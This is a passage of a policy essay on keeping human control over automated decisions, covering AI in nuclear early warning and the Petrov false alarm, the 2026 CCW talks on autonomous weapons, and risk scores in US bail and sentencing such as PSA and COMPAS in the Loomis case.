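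Other forums have done no better. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting, Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

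### What the leader knows in those minutes

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. Before the president can decide, satellites have to detect the launch, radars have to confirm it and officers have to assess it. An order to retaliate takes several minutes to carry out. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that this left him six minutes to decide.

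Nobody can examine raw sensor data in six minutes, so the president has to rely on a warning that other people and machines have judged credible. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how officers process, verify and present the information, which could give a leader more time and fewer false alarms. But software that filters the warning also influences what the leader believes. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI will overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots during a crisis. Former military officials have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that nuclear decisions depend on, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.,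 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

A president who launches because of a false warning has kept every promise that covers only the decision.

Some arithmetic shows why a warning deserves doubt even when the system is very good. Suppose that it detects every real attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, then roughly:

chance that an alarm is real = *p* ÷ (*p* + *f*)

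If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *f* is 1 in 1,000 (both invented figures), an alarm is real about 1 percent of the time. If a second sensor with the same error rate also raises the alarm, and the two sensors fail independently, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91 percent, because the chance that both are wrong on the same day is only 1 in 1,000,000. But if one program interprets both feeds and misreads them for the same reason, the chance that the attack is real stays near 1 percent, even though the leader sees two confirmations.

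The result also depends on the political situation. In a crisis severe enough to put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, a single alarm would be about 91 percent likely to be real. A false alarm would therefore be hardest to dismiss when both sides were most prepared to fire.

### The Petrov false alarm

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the country's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but he had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Within minutes, and without proof, he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

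Petrov explained his reasoning in later interviews, including one with The Washington Post in 1999. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence at that stage, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. He also thought his civilian training had helped, and that colleagues the army had taught mainly to obey might have reported the alarm as genuine. Even so, he later put his confidence at no better than fifty-fifty.

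His doubt depended on knowing what a real attack should look like and where the system was weak. He also had a second sensor to consult, and his job required him to make a judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had few of these advantages.

Petrov was also lucky in the kind of error he faced. His best reason for doubting the alarm was that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. If the reflections had produced 200 false launches, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

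Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which may overstate his role. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that a satellite alarm alone would not have led to a launch, because the Soviet system had further checks. Still, a report from Petrov that the attack was real would have reached leaders already on edge. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were at their worst in years.

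Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. He believed that they could not reward him without embarrassing the people responsible for the faulty system. An officer who expects that treatment has a reason to forward the next alarm and leave others to judge whether it is false.

If a program had replaced Petrov, the Soviet Union could still have met the standard in the Biden–Xi statement, because a human leader would have made the launch decision. The American, British and French formula gives a stronger reason to keep a person in his job, since judging whether a warning is real is plainly critical to informing the decision. But it does not specify whether that person must assess the evidence independently or may simply pass on the software's conclusion.

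### Why this promise was easier to make

A government gives up little by promising to keep the launch decision in human hands. Leaders have strong reasons to keep this power from their own generals, let alone from a program. Countries with missile submarines that can survive a first strike can wait before retaliating, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack. The promise also covers only one decision, whereas Maven can process thousands of targets a day. A similar rule for conventional weapons would restrict how armies fight every day and take away the speed they buy the software for.

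The agreement is also easier for governments to accept because it covers only the decision to launch. They can still automate early warning and attack planning.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which remains a motive for automation. An enemy may not believe a threat of retaliation if carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the response to a machine gives up the option of backing down, which makes the threat more believable but also makes an accident more dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. It could send launch orders to the missile force if an attack had destroyed the leadership, although most accounts say a crew in a bunker made the final decision.

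### Whether anyone can check

No outsider can currently verify a state's promise that a human will decide on nuclear launch. Inspectors can count missile silos and submarines, but the requirement for human approval may exist only in software and written procedures, and no nuclear state is likely to let a rival study its command network. An inspector who did get in might see an officer at a console without learning whether that officer ever rejects a warning. Engineers could also remove the approval step after the inspectors left.

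A country that broke the rule to frighten an enemy would have to announce that it had automated its response, because a secret threat deters nobody. But a country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might automate without announcing it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

Governments could do more at home, where secrecy is less of an obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind, and warns that integration is already under way without adequate safeguards. Such a review could check whether two warning sensors share software, and whether the officers who assess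 an alarm can see the data behind it. A government could announce that it had done the review without revealing the results, though rivals would be unable to verify the claim.

Rivals can also talk to each other. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China and the United States took a more practical step in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). A call could not settle whether a warning was real, because an attacker would deny an attack. But it could give a leader information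 from outside their own sensors and software, such as news of a test launch or a malfunction on the other side.

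## International talks on human control of weapons

No treaty requires a person to approve an attack with conventional weapons. Governments have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to draft "an instrument" that may or may not be legally binding. Even Russia, which blocked a stronger mandate, accepts that people should control their weapons. Governments disagree about whether existing law requires such control and about who should decide how much is enough.

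### What an attacker already has to do

International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. Under the rule of *distinction*, armed forces may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

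The duty to take precautions comes closest to describing what a person must do. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 sets no minimum time for these checks, and a crew under missile attack can lawfully do less than a planner who has a week. A state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation, while individuals face prosecution only for serious breaches, such as deliberately attacking civilians.

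Suppose an army launches a weapon at a parked military truck at noon, and a school bus stops beside the truck at 12:20. Anyone watching would have to call off the strike. If nobody is watching, the strike will stop only if the weapon can recognise the bus and break off by itself.

Article 36 requires a state to determine, long before any attack, whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The answer for a rifle depends little on where soldiers carry it, but reviewers of a weapon that finds its own targets have to ask whether it can tell a tank from a tractor in the places where the state plans to use it. They could approve it for the open sea but not for a city, or only with an operator watching. Reviewers can therefore require human control of a particular weapon, even though Article 36 doesn't mention human control.

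Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, each state reviews its own weapons by a procedure it designs, and it does not have to publish the result. Türkiye and the United States are not bound by Article 36 because they have not joined the protocol.

### Whether the law implies human control

The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, not just its category. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that classifying mobile rocket launchers as military objects doesn't establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the individual target. Sari concludes that a commander cannot complete verification when switching on an autonomous weapon, because the duty lasts until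 someone or something has identified the actual target.

If Sari is right, either a person or the machine must do part of the verification after launch. Supporters of a human-control rule say it must be a person, because Article 57 is addressed to people who plan and decide on attacks. Opponents answer that the duty is to do what is feasible, and that a commander can meet it by choosing a reliable sensor. If human operators misidentified five vehicles in a hundred and a machine misidentified two, insisting on the human could mean taking fewer precautions.

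The opponents have a good point about identification if the error rates are no worse outside the test range. Their argument is weaker on proportionality, which requires weighing expected deaths against a military gain that may change during the battle, because there is no agreed right answer to test a machine against. A commander can make that judgment in advance only if the weapon operates in a small enough area, and for a short enough time, to foresee who will be there. Existing law therefore gives good grounds for requiring commanders to understand and limit an autonomous weapon, but weaker grounds for requiring a human in the loop for every shot.

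### How the standards differ in practice

The main national and international standards each pair a vague adjective with a different noun. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human *judgment*". Britain requires "context-appropriate human *involvement*", which the Ministry of Defence applies through JSP 936, its rulebook for dependable AI. Many other states and the Red Cross want "meaningful human *control*".

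Involvement is the easiest of the three to show, since a person who only types in a search area is involved. According to a 2022 British policy paper, involvement could mean supervising a system in real time or just setting the limits within which it operates. Judgment requires some thought about the use of force, but a commander can do that before launch. Control suggests that the person can also affect what happens after launch.

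Consider a drone that patrols ten kilometres of road for six hours and attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises, without asking anyone.

| Standard | What the person contributes | Whether the drone is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | A decision about how, when and where to use force | Yes, if it passes the Pentagon's tests and reviews |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (Britain) | Supervision, or limits set in advance | Probably, if the road and the hours suit the setting |
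| Meaningful human control (many states) | Real influence over the use of force | Doubtful, unless someone understands how it chooses and can stop it |
| The Red Cross's proposed limits | Supervision and the ability to intervene in time | Only where civilians are absent, and for a limited time and area |

In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for military AI that are partly based on the American approach. The principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the British and American standards, they are policy rather than treaty law.

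*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the draft on which the experts based their final year of talks, combined the competing terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase included each side's preferred word but did not make it clearer whether the patrolling drone would be acceptable.

### The Red Cross's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) reported that experts broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, but were less clear about what kind of control and how much. In May 2021 the ICRC proposed rules that depend less on which of these adjectives is used.

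One proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would likely cover a weapon that changes its own targeting rules after deployment. It would add fairly little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target.

The other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would be a bigger change. Attacking a soldier becomes unlawful once the soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a machine may fail to recognise this. A tank's legal status rarely changes so fast. The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's sensor trigger a person's death. But the line between people and equipment is as unclear here as in the Pentagon's exemptions, and the ban would apply even if a future weapon recognised surrender better than frightened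 soldiers do.

All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. They would have to limit the duration, area and scale of each use, and a person would have to supervise and be able to intervene in time. An engineer can build a time limit into a weapon and an investigator can check it afterwards, which is much harder to do with a requirement for "meaningful" human control.

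### Ten years of meetings and a draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and since 1995 have banned lasers designed to blind. States held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any member state can take part in the group.

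In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start treaty negotiations. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the convention's parties.

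The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch stated for the record that only the system's capability matters, not the purpose of its design. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore fit the description even if an army promised to keep that mode switched off, whereas the Pentagon's classification depends partly on intended use.

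He also explained that attackers have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if they picked the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If the system chooses targets from a category, it counts as autonomous. The patrolling drone would count, but a swarm sent after one tank formation apparently would not, at least until the tanks scattered. That situation is also a hard case under the Pentagon's definition.

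Sari thinks the description may cover far more than weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he notes that earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires only that they operate together. In a military network, one sensor may detect a target, a program may process the data and any of several weapons may fire, with no combination fixed in advance. Each part might then need an Article 36 review. This could bring scrutiny to some targeting software that Pentagon weapons policy does not cover, though not to a system like Maven, where a person approves every strike. But a state would struggle to review a combination that first forms in battle.

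The agreed elements include human judgment and control to ensure that armies comply with the law, and steps to reduce risk and preserve accountability. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. States still disagreed sharply over what these elements meant. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control. It also opposed using them as a step towards a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

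### The arguments over a treaty

At a preparatory meeting in September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI, that nobody had given convincing reasons for extra restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia called human control an important way to ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

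The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news service Jurist. The country largely favours leaving controls to individual states, within humanitarian law, according to a summary of a Guardian report in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Governments can agree on voluntary norms faster than on a treaty and revise them as the technology changes. A ban based on today's weapons might also block a more accurate system later. As with the promises on nuclear launch, outsiders could not easily verify compliance, so a treaty might restrain mainly the countries that obey it.

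Supporters of binding rules reply that governments wrote the laws of war with human decisions in mind. Austria added that without common rules, each country would develop its own interpretation and weaken the law for everyone. This is a strong answer to Russia, because a state that chooses its own definition of human control can call almost any arrangement control. It is also a reason for precise limits, since a treaty that required "meaningful control" without defining it would leave governments nearly as much room. Verification is difficult, but military lawyers and national courts could still apply a binding rule, and suppliers would find it harder to sell prohibited weapons openly.

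Support for these rules grew during the November conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates the count, since Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The figure also comes from a campaign that wants a treaty, but it still suggests that opponents were well outnumbered.

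### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and Russia delayed it on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). The parties' previous annual meeting had lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

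Delegates considered two timetables. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. A clear majority backed Schialer's slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

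Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written with open sympathy for a treaty, describes how the draft text changed during the talks. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", at first presumed to be a protocol, but that presumption was later removed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both had been removed.

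The parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that states will choose between them after the drafting is done.

The change of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, and the result was a binding treaty. Unlike that committee, the weapons experts do not know what kind of document they are writing, and nothing in the agreed phrase requires the document to prohibit anything.

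### What consensus does to the result

Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. The majority can therefore pass only what the most reluctant party prefers to no agreement. The expert group's mandate was expiring, so without a deal its work would have ended. Supporters of a treaty had more to lose from that than governments content with existing law, and they made most of the concessions.

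They may have had more leverage than they used. Russia had said in September that moving the talks to another forum would be "counterproductive", so it too had a reason to keep them from collapsing. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", and it does let the experts draft actual provisions. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, but the parties have yet to decide on legal force, and any of them will be able to veto that decision too.

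Consensus is useful because countries are more likely to accept a text they helped write, and rules on autonomous weapons would achieve more if the countries that build most of them took part. But parties to the CCW choose which protocols to join, so a protocol adopted over Russia's objection would not have bound Russia. Russia's veto therefore prevents other states from binding themselves within the convention.

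States that want a treaty on AI weapons can negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions came from separate talks after efforts under the CCW fell short, and the UN General Assembly can open negotiations by a vote. On October 29, 163 countries supported a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons, though voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties, and would probably stay out of this one. The states that joined could still agree on firm limits for their own forces, without weakening them to win Russian and American support.

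## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American criminal courts already have the human decision-maker that many countries want for weapons. A judge or another judicial officer decides whether to release a defendant before trial and how long a convicted person's sentence will be. In many courts, that official first sees a score from a *risk assessment instrument*, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Although the score is only advice, field studies in Wisconsin, Utah, Kentucky and Virginia show that it changes some decisions, but seldom with the results reformers hoped for.

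### How a record becomes a score

More than 40 US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for bail decisions. Its developers began with about 1.5 million cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant had been free at some point before trial, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. They tested 960 possible risk factors and chose nine. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that use the tool, shows which factors count towards each of the PSA's three predictions.

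| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger and the current offence is violent |
| Current violent offence | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Either kind of conviction counts | Yes | Either kind of conviction counts |
| Prior felony conviction | Either kind of conviction counts | Yes | Either kind of conviction counts |
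| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court more than two years ago | Yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Each factor adds points under a formula that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the tool, published in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). In the score for the risk of missing court, a pending charge and a prior conviction add one point each. One missed court date in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and an older missed date adds one. The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge, a prior conviction and one recent missed date has four points and a score of 4. A second recent missed date would raise the total to six points and the score to 5.

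Anyone with the record and the formula can check a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score. Courts must calculate it with software to avoid errors, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) directs them to show the result for all nine factors in every report.

The PSA only predicts risk, and a separate local policy matches its scores to release conditions, such as cash bail or regular check-ins. For the same scores, one county's policy could therefore recommend release and another's cash bail, depending on how much risk local officials will tolerate, which is a value judgment they make before the judge sees the case.

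COMPAS, the tool in Paul Zilly's case, is much harder to check because its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret. It combines a defendant's criminal file with an interview and shows the result as three bars, each from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, an association of pretrial agencies, recommends transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated tools.

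### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state dropped the other three charges, but under Wisconsin practice the judge could still consider them.

The background report for Eric Loomis's sentencing hearing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its measures. It also included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which he said suggested that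 Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process. His first complaint was that he could not test its accuracy because the formula was secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and argue that the resulting score was wrong. This answer was incomplete, because Loomis could have shown, for example, that police had arrested him eleven times rather than twelve, but not that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. A defendant with a PSA score can dispute both the facts used and the weight given to them.

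He also argued that a sentence must fit the individual, whereas COMPAS estimates risk for a group. Wisconsin's own corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for risk of violence, even without ever having committed a violent offence. The court thought using the score was acceptable if it was one factor among several.

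Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS used gender. The two sides disagreed about how, and the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on it.

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence in July 2016. Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

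These rules are hard to apply together. A judge may use a score to help decide whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, but not to determine whether the offender goes to prison. For Loomis these were practically the same question, because Horne sent him to prison by ruling out probation. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the distinction in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Whether a judge has done one or the other depends on the judge's state of mind, which nobody else can observe and the judge may not know.

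### What the written warnings can do

The court ordered that any background report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and give judges five cautions:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the score.
- The score can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
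- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers developed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The last caution could plainly help, since Judge Babler cut Zilly's sentence after learning the same fact.

The other cautions are harder to use because they give a judge reasons to doubt a score but don't indicate how far off it might be. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority defendants still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should be a 6. Lowering every Black defendant's score would mean sentencing people partly by race, which due process forbids. The caution about Wisconsin has the same weakness, since an unvalidated score could be too high or too low. And because the text is the same in every report, it can't help a judge identify which defendants' scores are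 wrong.

Loomis's own case suggests that such warnings may not work, though it is only one case. His report already carried a warning against using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison, yet both the prosecutor and the judge, Horne, cited the score on that question. The court treated the warning as evidence that Horne knew the score's limits, but did not ask whether it had changed what he did.

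Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone beyond a warning and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would at least make judges think about the score, although they could reuse the same paragraph and may not understand the tool well enough to do better. The Supreme Court itself had trouble understanding COMPAS. It refused to let Northpointe file a brief, and Abrahamson wrote that the justices then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. She also cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. If that is right, courts could stop using the secret formula without losing accuracy.

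### Whether an appeal court can tell if a score was decisive

A score is decisive if the sentence would have been different without it. In Loomis's case, the best evidence on this point was a statement by the sentencing judge, Horne, at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Horne may have been right, but he was defending a decision of his that had been challenged, and nobody could repeat the hearing without the score to check.

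Risk scores are based largely on criminal history, so a judge who follows a high score can nearly always meet the requirement to give independent reasons for the sentence by citing that history. A defendant must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

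The rule also discourages judges from being candid about the score's influence. Babler acknowledged that the score had lengthened Zilly's sentence, whereas Horne said it had added nothing, and the court upheld his decision. A judge who knows about both cases has a good reason to say that the score merely confirmed the sentence.

### What the score changed in Dane County

Researchers can measure the average effect of risk scores on decisions, which an appeal court cannot see in a single case. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a Harvard team gave court commissioners, the judicial officers who decide bail, the PSA score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners could release a defendant on a "signature bond", with no payment, or require cash, and they were free to ignore the recommendation.

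*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, commissioners granted signature bonds in 58 percent of cases without the PSA and 45 percent with it. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. The score therefore changed the bail decision for at least 13 in every 100 of these defendants, but an appeal court could not have identified them from the case files.

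Despite these changes, the trial found no significant effect on new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent in the other group. The team offers two tentative explanations. The PSA may have separated risks poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect on defendants' behavior. The team estimates that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

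In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the PSA's recommendation changed about 5.6 percent of decisions to match it. If the bail decision affected whether one in twenty of those defendants committed misconduct, and every change was for the better, the PSA would have prevented misconduct in roughly three cases per 1,000. A trial of that size could not detect an effect that small.

Risk scores predict what will happen if a defendant goes free, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that outcome. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates defendants who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would reoffend either way, those bail would deter, and those it would cause to reoffend. Two defendants with the same high score may belong to different groups, and cash bail makes sense as prevention only for those it would deter.

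The Dane County figures come from a single county with few decision-makers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to show that the measured effect on decisions could change with how cases are assigned to judges. The finding on new arrests is less surprising, given that bail seemed to deter few people.

### Why a recommendation changes more than a prediction

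In June 2011, a new Kentucky policy added a recommendation that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* explains that Kentucky's scale ran from 0 to 24 points, with high risk starting at 14. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after the policy change, leniency was recommended only for those with 13. Albright compared the gap in lenient decisions between these two groups before and after the change. The policy also required judges to consider risk levels, which they had previously used in about 80 percent of cases, so part of the change in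 the gap could reflect the risk prediction rather than the recommendation. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff.

The effect extended to the easiest cases. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything about them from the score.

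Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the judge's exposure to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the advice can share responsibility with whoever designed it. Judges may also have read the policy as an instruction from the state, which would produce much the same pattern. Under either explanation, a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's knowledge of the defendant.

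A case from Dane County shows how a risk score can protect an official from blame. Commissioner Brian Asmus called the bail decision for Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before, a "close call". The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended release with no conditions, and Asmus agreed. PBS Wisconsin reports that Armstrong came to court two months later but missed his sentencing hearing that October. If Asmus had released him against the recommendation, the choice would have looked like his alone.

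### When judges reject the advice

Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. Judges disagree with risk tools far more often. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from Dane County, where decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when the decision-maker had not seen it and 24.5 percent when they had.

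Those departures appear to have done some good. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the human decisions, and following them automatically would have imposed cash bail on more defendants who would not have missed court or committed a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone was less accurate than the human decision-makers at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime. But seeing the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the decision-makers, who did not reliably override them in the right cases.

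In Utah, by contrast, judges were often harsher than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended. They made the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing and no argument from either side. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up. In a randomised trial with 9,855 cases, Imai and colleagues report that judges set cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases without the PSA and 46.1 percent with it. Among defendants whom the PSA would have released, the share given cash bail fell from about 80 to 72 percent. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on values. The more harmful one considers cash bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

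Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing shows why a judge's departure from a recommendation is not always a mistake. The state's tool recommends alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk felony offenders. Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, described an early finding that offenders just above the low-risk cutoff were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it. Judges clearly paid attention to the scores, but the published version by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration, partly because judges systematically departed from the recommendations.

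In simulations, following the tool strictly would have sent fewer people to prison but given young defendants longer sentences. Young defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the tool recommends may be pursuing a legitimate aim that the risk score doesn't include, even though the decision counts as an error when judged only by crime prevention.

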